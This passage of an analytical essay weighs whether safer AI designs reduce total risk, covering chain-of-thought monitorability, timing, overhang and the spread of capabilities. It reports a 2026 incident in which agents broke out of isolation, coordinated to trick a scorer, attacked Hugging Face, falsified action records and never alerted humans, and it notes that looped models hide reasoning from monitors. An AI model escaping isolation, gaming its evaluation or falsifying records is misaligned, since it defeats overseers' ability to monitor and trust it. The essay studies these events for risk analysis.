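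However, a fall in flags is hard to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's (illustrative numbers), flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI also found improvement on other alignment tests, so missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

Astra's design raises a further concern. An ordinary language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so a long argument has to go through the written text. Someone later claimed that Habryka's prediction about hidden reasoning had failed, mainly because such models struggled to combine even two facts internally, for instance to name the capital of the country where a given composer was born. Habryka replied that models answer most fairly hard questions correctly without written steps and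 need them only for the hardest.

A "looped" model runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in its text. Researchers at Meta tried a related idea in 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to feed its internal state back to itself instead of writing out its steps. It solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles that required planning ahead, compared with about 78% when it reasoned in writing. On school mathematics problems it did worse, solving 34% compared with 43% when it reasoned in writing. Hidden reasoning can therefore improve performance on some tasks, which gives developers a reason to use it.

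Astra reportedly uses a looped design. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed more by the example Astra set than by its own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

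### What the July agents wrote and did

The most detailed evidence about agents in use comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

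OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity test tasks and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. An AI classifier, which could assign several aims to one agent, reviewed a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. It found this aim in 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and an aim of helping other agents in 21.

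Agents were often frank in their chains of thought. They wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One declined to take part and another held back from the most disruptive actions, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents considered alerting a human in three to six cases, but never did so. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning.

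This supports Christiano on readability but is strong evidence against his expectation that a readable agent would avoid unacceptable sub-plans. The agents could recognise such a plan, describe it in words and carry it out anyway. Readable reasoning makes a system safer only if someone reads it in time and can intervene. The incident was so large that reading the reasoning was difficult even afterwards. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents do much of the reading. The reading agents made errors that a careful person would mostly have avoided, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The figures may therefore contain mistakes, and they describe agents selected because they had used the message board.

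OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring for misalignment to all external use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. A competitor that skipped this monitoring would spend less on computing.

### Scoring the predictions

The clearest evidence for the effect of end-to-end training comes from DeepSeek. Its R1 paper reported that reinforcement learning on final answers alone raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from about 16% to more than 70%.

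| Prediction in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: written reasoning and tools will add more and more over immediate answers | Reasoning models and tool-using agents lead the field | Right |
| Christiano: models trained end to end will still reason and divide up work in ways people can follow | True of the July agents, less certain for Astra | Mostly right so far |
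| Christiano: 50% chance that splitting tasks among separate model calls helps about as much as chain of thought | Wijk and colleagues relied on nested teams of agents, but there is no clean comparison | Open |
| Christiano: end-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | DeepSeek's results | Wrong |
| Christiano: agents could be as useful as people before serious reward hacking appears | The July attempts to trick the scorer | Wrong for the agents developers built |
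| Habryka: developers will use more end-to-end training, with large gains | DeepSeek's results and later reasoning models | Right |
| Habryka: chain of thought will become less faithful as models improve | Astra's lower monitorability | Probably right |
| Habryka: internal reasoning will take over from chain of thought | Leading models still write out their reasoning, though looped designs have arrived | Not yet |
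| Habryka: elaborate agent designs will matter little | Voyager, and the nested agents in the METR investigation | Doubtful |

Christiano partly shared the prediction about faithfulness, since he expected written reasoning to become less informative on questions of any fixed difficulty. He predicted more accurately than Habryka what the systems would look like, but Habryka better predicted how companies would train them, which matters more for total risk. Christiano's main claim, that agents made of readable steps are safer at equal capability, may still be true, but the industry added training that he had not defended. Someone who promoted language-model agents in 2023 because of his claim would have based their estimate of the safety benefit on a design that competition later changed.

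### Why the agents misbehaved

The cause of the problem partly determines whether more competition makes it worse. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio blames the way companies train their leading models. Bengio proposed Scientist AI, so his diagnosis also supports his own alternative.

In Bengio's account, a model learns to imitate human writing and picks up the goals of the people who wrote it. After reinforcement learning, it acts as though it were still seeking rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a strong enough goal-seeker will tend to pursue both without being told to. Agents with overlapping goals also benefit from cooperating. Because larger models with longer training are better at finding ways to reach their goals, he expects the misbehaviour could become more severe unless companies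 change how they train models.

A narrower explanation is that OpenAI ran a badly designed test with weak protections. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and Wijk and colleagues think this led agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards.

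The two explanations are compatible, because an impossible task explains when an agent looks for a way to cheat but not why it cheats instead of reporting that the task can't be done. Some details don't fit Bengio's account well. Agents volunteered to help the others by running experiments likely to ruin their own scores. This looks more like imitation of human teamwork, or training to collaborate, than the pursuit of individual reward. But several of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of a good score.

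It would be useful to test whether similar behaviour appears in ordinary tasks that agents can complete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and made 18,000 posts on a German message board, apparently to communicate while retrieving information from the web. This was less severe, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to impossible hacking tasks. According to Common Dreams, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, found reports of AI systems scheming against their users nearly five times as often as in October. It counted posts on the social media platform X, so wider use and greater public interest could account for some of the rise. Running the same model on possible and impossible tasks, before and after reinforcement learning, would provide better evidence. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did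 not cover how the July behaviour arose in training.

### Estimating which features will last

An analyst can allow for all this by breaking the claim of safety into parts:

1. List the features that make the paradigm safe.
2. Ask of each one whether a developer could gain performance, speed or money by removing it.
3. Estimate the chance that each feature is still present in the systems people use when the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous.

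Suppose an analyst had done this in 2023 for language-model agents, with illustrative chances. The first feature is that the model learns most of what it knows from human writing. Removing that would cost a developer a great deal, so it gets 90%. Readable reasoning helps developers find errors but may limit performance, so it gets 60%. The absence of end-to-end training on outcomes gets 50%, because such training might bring large gains. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them survive is

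0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27%.

The three features probably don't survive or fail independently. Training on outcomes might make reasoning less readable. If readability has an 80% chance of surviving without such training and a 40% chance with it, its overall chance is still 60%, but the chance that all three features survive rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. However the features are related, the chance that all three survive can't exceed 50%, the chance for the feature least likely to survive.

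The effect on risk depends on whether each feature is essential or the others can partly make up for its loss. Suppose the system carries a 1% risk with all three features and its rival carries 5%. If losing any feature removes the whole advantage, and the losses are independent, the expected risk is 0.27 × 1% + 0.73 × 5%, or about 3.9%, and the approach needs a displacement ratio of 0.78 to break even. If the risk is only 2% after losing one feature and reaches 5% after losing two, the expected risk is about 2.5% and the ratio falls to 0.5. Both ratios are far above the 0.2 needed for the original design.

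A developer's promise to keep a safety feature should only moderately raise the estimated chance that the feature survives. OpenAI describes readable reasoning as a core goal of its research, but monitorability still fell. The estimate also has to cover everyone who builds such systems. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping a feature, the chance that they all keep it is only 59%.

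The calculation also helps show where support would do the most good. If the three features survive independently, making the first certain to survive would raise the chance of keeping all three only from 27% to 30%. Raising the third feature's chance from 50% to 80%, perhaps through an industry standard or a cheaper way to get the same performance, would raise it to 43%.

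## Counting the effect of earlier arrival

A safer paradigm can raise total risk without losing any of its safety features, because it brings powerful AI sooner. This is most likely if the approach works well. A useful product earns money that pays for more chips and researchers, and its methods may improve other developers' systems. Safety itself can also speed things up, since a cautious company may release a system that it would have held back if it had seemed dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that his own company, Anthropic, faces this problem. He argues that rivals copy its safety practices more readily when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

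Earlier arrival gives safety researchers fewer years to find methods that work, and governments fewer years to pass laws and learn to enforce them. Governments may find it harder than researchers to speed up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

An analyst has to estimate how many years sooner dangerous capability arrives than in the baseline, and then how much those years would have lowered the risk.

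### The risks of waiting

Extra years are only worth having if the world gets through them safely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) with other threats to humanity's survival. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a particular event. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence can help prevent other catastrophes.

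McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He calls both figures very uncertain. For other threats he uses Ord's estimates, which are about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much less for natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Together these state risks come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds, and it would still lower total risk if either guess were far off.

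The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delay. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it might help humanity avoid all of these dangers, which is a reason to hurry. McAleese objects that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research.

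McAleese's figures give a rough limit on how far AI could be brought forward without raising total risk. Suppose AI would arrive after all the other technologies, by which time research had cut AI's own risk to 30%. Total risk would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.92, or about 36%. If AI came first and removed the other dangers completely, its own risk could be as high as 36% without making the total worse. If research lowers AI risk by one percentage point a year, hurrying therefore reduces total risk only if it brings AI forward by less than about six years. McAleese would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which changes the order of arrival without taking time from alignment research.

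Delay can also change who builds the AI. As chips become cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including small ones with no money for a safety team. A war between major powers could end the cooperation that made the delay possible. But McAleese thinks genetic enhancement might eventually produce researchers better able to solve the alignment problem.

### Overhang and the time that comes back

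Speeding up AI progress by a day now may bring powerful AI less than a day sooner. Paul Christiano relied on this in his 2023 defence of language-model agents. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agent design, and design mattered a great deal, then there was an overhang, meaning capability that developers could reach quickly with a small investment. As the commercial rewards grew, somebody would make that investment and performance would jump. Improving agents earlier would use up the easy gains and slow later progress.

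Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, and in many cases much more. Researchers could then study dangerous failures in the laboratory, using systems close to the ones they worry about, and many more people would be working on the problem. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier.

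If c is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day in present days, then one day of acceleration has a net effect of

−1 + c × v present days.

The middle column below uses Christiano's value for a later day. The other two columns are illustrative, as is the first row.

| Days returned later (c) | Later day worth 1 present day | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
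| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

His central guesses give exactly zero, even though powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner at c = 0.5. The world has less time in total but spends more of it with systems worth studying.

The value of c depends on which input to AI someone speeds up. Speeding up every input by one day must bring powerful AI one day sooner, so Christiano reasoned that c averages zero across inputs. It should be positive where investment is low, because that investment can easily grow later, and negative where investment is already high. He estimated that c is above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. A negative c means powerful AI arrives more than a day sooner for each day the input is sped up. This could happen with chips because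 factories take years to build, while the money and programmers needed to use more chips can arrive quickly.

c is positive only if others would have developed the same capability later, because otherwise there were no later gains for the early work to use up. A new safer paradigm may therefore not have a high c, even though the small investment behind it seems to suggest one. If there is a 40% chance that others would have done the work, and c is 0.5 if they would have and zero otherwise, the expected c is 0.2. If each later day is worth two present days, each day of acceleration then loses the equivalent of 0.6 present days.

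### The momentum objection

The AI safety company Conjecture rejected this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, arguing that removing an overhang is the same thing as discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain of thought, which it says a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for some years before AI companies trained models to use it. Conjecture thinks that gap slowed progress a great deal. It also argues that progress is roughly exponential for long periods, so a small early push can bring catastrophe much closer.

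Christiano replied that chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. Several people had found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release. Others in the discussion pointed out that if growth is exponential and a discovery moves AI today to where it would have been a year from now, every later milestone arrives exactly one year sooner, however steep the curve becomes. In Christiano's terms, c would be 0, which would remove the credit for time returned but add no further penalty.

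For c to be negative, the early success has to attract money or people that would not otherwise have come. Christiano had seen others claim that momentum works this way. He thought the question was not completely straightforward, but that both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI pointed strongly against the claim. Companies still need time to build chips and products and to train people, so he thought it plausible that making AI look a year better would bring powerful AI only half a year closer.

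Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. An early gain in capability therefore also speeds up research, though it does much less to speed up a chip factory. Research was one of the slower inputs that made c positive, so Christiano's guess for c may be too high for 2026. However, he expected AI systems that do research to make later time both more valuable and harder to get back, and thought the two effects cancel.

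He tentatively guessed that better agent design did slightly more good than harm, but he said he would hesitate to speed it up deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying. Commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher's effort would add little. In another discussion that year, he said faster AI progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. His argument implies that acceleration does less harm than it first appears to, which matters when an approach has other benefits to weigh against that harm.

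### Converting lost years into risk

Let g be the share of the remaining risk that one more year of preparation removes. Each year multiplies the risk by 1 − g, so powerful AI that arrives T years sooner carries a risk that is higher by a factor of

(1 − g)^(−T).

An approach that cuts risk by a share s, before allowing for timing, breaks even when the two effects cancel, at

T = log(1 − s) / log(1 − g) years.

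| Share of risk removed per year (g, illustrative) | Risk if AI arrives 1 year sooner | Risk if it arrives 5 years sooner | Lost years that a 40% cut in risk pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.02 | × 1.11 | 25 |
| 5% | × 1.05 | × 1.29 | 10 |
| 10% | × 1.11 | × 1.69 | 4.8 |
| 20% | × 1.25 | × 3.05 | 2.3 |
| 30% | × 1.43 | × 5.95 | 1.4 |

The faster safety work progresses, the more an early arrival adds to the risk. Someone who is optimistic about safety research should therefore worry more about having less time for it, if the risk is still large.

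The 40% has to be the cut in total risk once powerful AI arrives, after allowing for displacement, rather than the safety advantage of one system over another, because earlier arrival raises the risk from every developer, including those that never adopt the safer approach. In the first section's example of five developers, total risk falls from 22.6% to 12.4% when three of them switch. If their success also brings powerful AI two years sooner, and g is 10%, total risk is 15.2%, so most of the benefit remains. Powerful AI would have to arrive about six years sooner to cancel the benefit.

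When risks are high, the formula can give probabilities above 100%. For example, five lost years at g = 20% would turn a 40% risk into 122%. Multiplying the odds instead of the probability avoids this and gives about 67%.

An analyst who lets g rise over time and also applies Christiano's v counts the higher value of later time twice. This v is roughly the later value of g divided by its present value. If g is 5% now and will be 10% when AI is more powerful, a later year is worth about two present years. Losing two years now and getting one back later multiplies risk by 0.95^(−2) × 0.90, which is almost exactly 1, so risk barely changes. This matches the zero in Christiano's arithmetic.

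### What could fix the value of g

Published views imply very different values of g. McAleese guesses that risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, which gives a g of 2% at first. Because the yearly drop stays at one point, g rises to 10% by the time the risk has fallen to 10%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. He estimates 75% under Plan E, where there is almost no dedicated effort. If the ten years explained the whole difference, g would be about 21%, but Plan A also has far more investment and political support, so g is presumably lower.

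In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. If "greatly" means by half, g is between about 29% and 50%. At 50%, a paradigm that cut risk by 40% would lose its whole benefit by arriving nine months sooner.

These are all judgements, but researchers could gather better evidence. They could take one raw model, align copies of it with the best methods of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and compare how often each copy misbehaves on tests that the methods' inventors have not seen. The yearly improvement would give a value for the technical part of g, though only for failures that tests can detect in current models. Forecasters could estimate the risk for two arrival dates while assuming the same developers and the same political support. For institutions,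 analysts could record how long governments take to turn a known danger into a rule that companies follow. The White House accord came quickly, less than three months after the July attack on Hugging Face, but nobody can enforce it.

The value of g is unlikely to stay the same for long. McAleese expects researchers to use up the easy improvements first, which would lower g. But he also expects the number of researchers to grow, and their experiments to become more relevant as the models they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. Both would raise g. Amodei thinks the increase in relevance has been large. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. On this view, a paradigm that brings AI forward by a year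 could take away a great deal of preparation in 2026, though it would have taken away little in 2015.

### How much delay people want

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for better-run operations, alignment with human values, interpretability, and more testing. In November he proposed a 60-to-90-day waiting period during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models.

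Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks a year or two is far too little. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have nearly that much of a lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. The disagreement is partly about g. To cut a 20% risk to 1% (illustrative figures) in two years, g would have to be 78%, but over ten years 26% would be enough.

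Lifland also reports estimates of how much delay each measure would cause, and by these estimates the length of a pause is a poor guide to the delay. Pausing a large training run for six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The effect accumulates because each generation of models helps to build the next. At g = 10%, a four-month delay lowers risk by about 3.5%, for example from 10% to 9.65%.

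The same caution applies to acceleration. A safer paradigm that brings one training run forward by six weeks may barely change when powerful AI arrives, but one that makes AI better at AI research could change it far more.

Even supporters of delay need a point at which to stop waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay by Binder, weighs the one-off risk from AI against the background risk that accumulates in the meantime. In a simplified version, let r be the risk if AI arrives now and h the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe. Another year removes about g × r of risk and adds about h × (1 − r), since the other catastrophe makes a difference only if AI would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as

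r > h / (g + h).

If the state and step risks that McAleese lists are spread evenly over a century, h is about 0.09%. With g at 5%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls below about 1.8%. This fits Binder's finding that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favors a much shorter wait because he counts the people who would die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97%. When he allows for safety progress, the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years. It is shorter if progress is very slow, because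 waiting then achieves little, or very fast, because little waiting is needed.

The simplified rule explains the difference. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an h of 2.5% a year. With g still at 5%, waiting is then worthwhile only until the risk from AI falls to about a third. A forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would also affect the best date. Bostrom asks what would be best for people already alive, not what would minimise the risk of catastrophe, so his paper is not evidence that earlier arrival lowers total risk. It gives a separate benefit that some people will want to weigh against that risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of speed, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

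Other critics doubt that anyone can get the extra time. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, predicts that too few countries would join a pause for it to work. The reaction in September 2026 gave this prediction some support. President Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

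Christiano's estimate of v assumes that time is most valuable near the end. Bostrom makes the same assumption when he favors, in many cases, developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But the end is also when a race gives developers the strongest reason not to stop. If they spend the returned days racing, v could be below 1, and even a c of 0.9 would not make up for the time lost at the start.

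## Counting the spread of capability to others

People who develop a safer way to build AI also teach others how to build it. A rival may take the part that makes a system more capable and ignore the part that makes it safe. A displacement ratio that counts systems won't measure this, because the rival may run the same number of systems as before, each more capable. An analyst therefore has to ask who else gains from the work, how soon, and whether they adopt the safety along with the capability.

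### How capability reaches other developers

In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2, but its 2023 paper on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that by then better algorithms spread mainly through employees who changed companies, along with leaks and independent discovery. Supporters of a safer paradigm will probably publish more, because they want others to use it.

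| Route | What other developers gain | Whether the safety comes too |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A recipe they can change | Only the parts the recipe needs in order to work |
| Open weights (model parameters that anyone can download) | A finished system | At first, but users can alter the model |
| Training on another model's outputs, called distillation | Some of its abilities, without the cost of discovering how to produce them | Only the behaviour the copier chooses to imitate |
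| Trained staff | Practical knowledge that papers leave out | Depends on the new employer |
| Cheaper hardware | More computing power for any paradigm | No |
| Investor interest | Money for rivals and imitators | No |

The last two routes work even if the safer paradigm's developer keeps every technical detail secret. A product that sells well leads chipmakers to expand production, and the new chips will run any kind of AI. Strong sales also show investors that the field can be profitable.

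A developer can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own computers, which lets it watch for misuse and change the safeguards later. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing the weights gives up this control permanently. A competitor or a government might still steal weights that are kept private.

### Which safety features travel

A safety feature is more likely to spread with a capability when the capability depends on it. A language model learns about human values from the same text that teaches it grammar and chemistry, so a developer who copies the method gets the knowledge of values along with the capability. A developer can leave out refusal training, because the model could already do the task before it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra runs outside the model, so a developer who copied the model would have to build its own monitoring.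 Users can also remove added safeguards from open models, as Semafor notes in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

This is a harder test than whether a feature survives competition, because a copier loses an added feature simply by not reproducing it, while a developer under competitive pressure has to decide to remove a feature it already has.

Some features fall in between. For example, a developer copying the work who used all of Tice and colleagues' training text would get the benefit of its stories about well-behaved AI without trying, but one who assembled their own text could leave the stories out without losing capability.

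### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, an AI system's performance p depends on i, the money spent on computing power for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computation and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts computation into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Together they make up compute efficiency.

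Better efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders also advance. If everyone gets the improvement, leaders discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 900 units of effective compute. The leader can afford 100 units today and a follower 10, and efficiency triples every year. The leader reaches the capability in two years and the follower in about four. If a new method triples efficiency at once and the leader publishes it, they reach it in about one year and three years, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader keeps the method secret, the leader still takes one year but the follower takes about four. Compared with publishing,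 secrecy gives the world an additional year before the capability spreads, but the capability still first appears a year earlier than it would have without the new method.

Pilz and colleagues think this gap matters because governments and leading developers can use it to prepare. A leading developer might use its better model to find security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work everywhere, since even a very good protein-prediction model may not be enough to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with the help of a weaker one.

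The gap can grow if leaders increase their spending faster than others, as OpenAI did when it went from about $4.6 million of compute for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. It can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which more compute adds little practical benefit.

Pilz and colleagues also give examples of how quickly the price of a fixed capability has fallen. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what the training would have cost two years earlier. Costs fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year in the first example and 3.2 in the second, but both examples are old and cover only training.

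Epoch AI, a research organisation, offers a newer comparison using an index that combines scores on many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute, though it calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Better algorithms may not explain the whole difference, because a later developer can also save compute by training on other models' outputs.

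### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

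All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see. But the analysis also warns that private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

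Cyber skills matter more to total risk than furniture assembly does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't adjust its methods to get the best out of them.

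The results of a later test by AISI and its American counterpart were less even. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a record for open models at exploiting software flaws but remained far behind the leading American models. It also helped with offensive operations without objecting. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which would make sense if imitation passes on common skills better than rare ones. An analyst should therefore use a lag measured on the dangerous capability itself where one exists, though even that is likely to change with the next release.

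In 2025, Ord gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, a reason to expect slower spread. Developers were increasingly improving their systems by letting them reason for longer on each task (inference) instead of training larger models. A developer pays for a larger training run mainly once, but if it gets the same improvement from ten times as much inference, each use costs about ten times as much. Ord imagined a system that could have done human-level work for a dollar an hour but instead cost $10,000 an hour, because two generations of progress had come from inference.

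At that price, even someone with the weights couldn't run many copies. Researchers could study the system before it became common. But only the rich could use the best AI, and Ord worried most about a company or government using it privately at enormous expense. He also expected the price to fall. A drop from $10,000 to $1 would take four years if the price fell tenfold each year, or more than eight years if it fell threefold each year.

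The open models that AISI tested were much cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Inference costs may therefore restrict access to the newest capability but do little to restrict access to last year's.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety researchers can also advance general capability directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains capabilities externalities in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They compare a new model that is only safer than its predecessor with one that is also more capable. Greater capability can help a model avoid accidents, but it can also make deliberate misuse or a loss of control more dangerous, so the second model's effect on total risk is less clear.

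One of their examples is training a model on what users prefer. Users prefer more intelligent answers, so this training also makes the model more generally capable. Another is truthfulness, which includes honesty and accuracy. Work on accuracy obviously adds to capability, but work on honesty need not.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it raises scores on ordinary tests of ability. They want safety work to improve the balance between the two, and ideally to leave general capability unchanged. They answer the objection that researchers need more capable systems to study future dangers by arguing that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

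Their advice conflicts with the search for a low alignment tax. A method with a negative tax, such as human-feedback training, also attracts companies that don't care about safety, and some may find a way to get the performance without the safety. A negative tax therefore raises the estimates of both adoption and spread, and an analyst who counts it only under adoption will be too optimistic.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. The study combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

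| Safety property (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

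Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could present a larger model as a safety advance by quoting one of these safety scores. A high correlation suggests that the property would have improved anyway as models grew, so the baseline already includes much of the benefit, even if the property is valuable.

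Later tests of AI agents show how unstable such correlations can be. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. On one benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five real models. More capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

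Other studies also disagree with one another:

- *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable computer-using agents were generally safer, though it leaves out the attempts in which an agent failed to complete the task.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families. Violations fell in five families and rose in four, including a rise of 22.8 percentage points for Grok.
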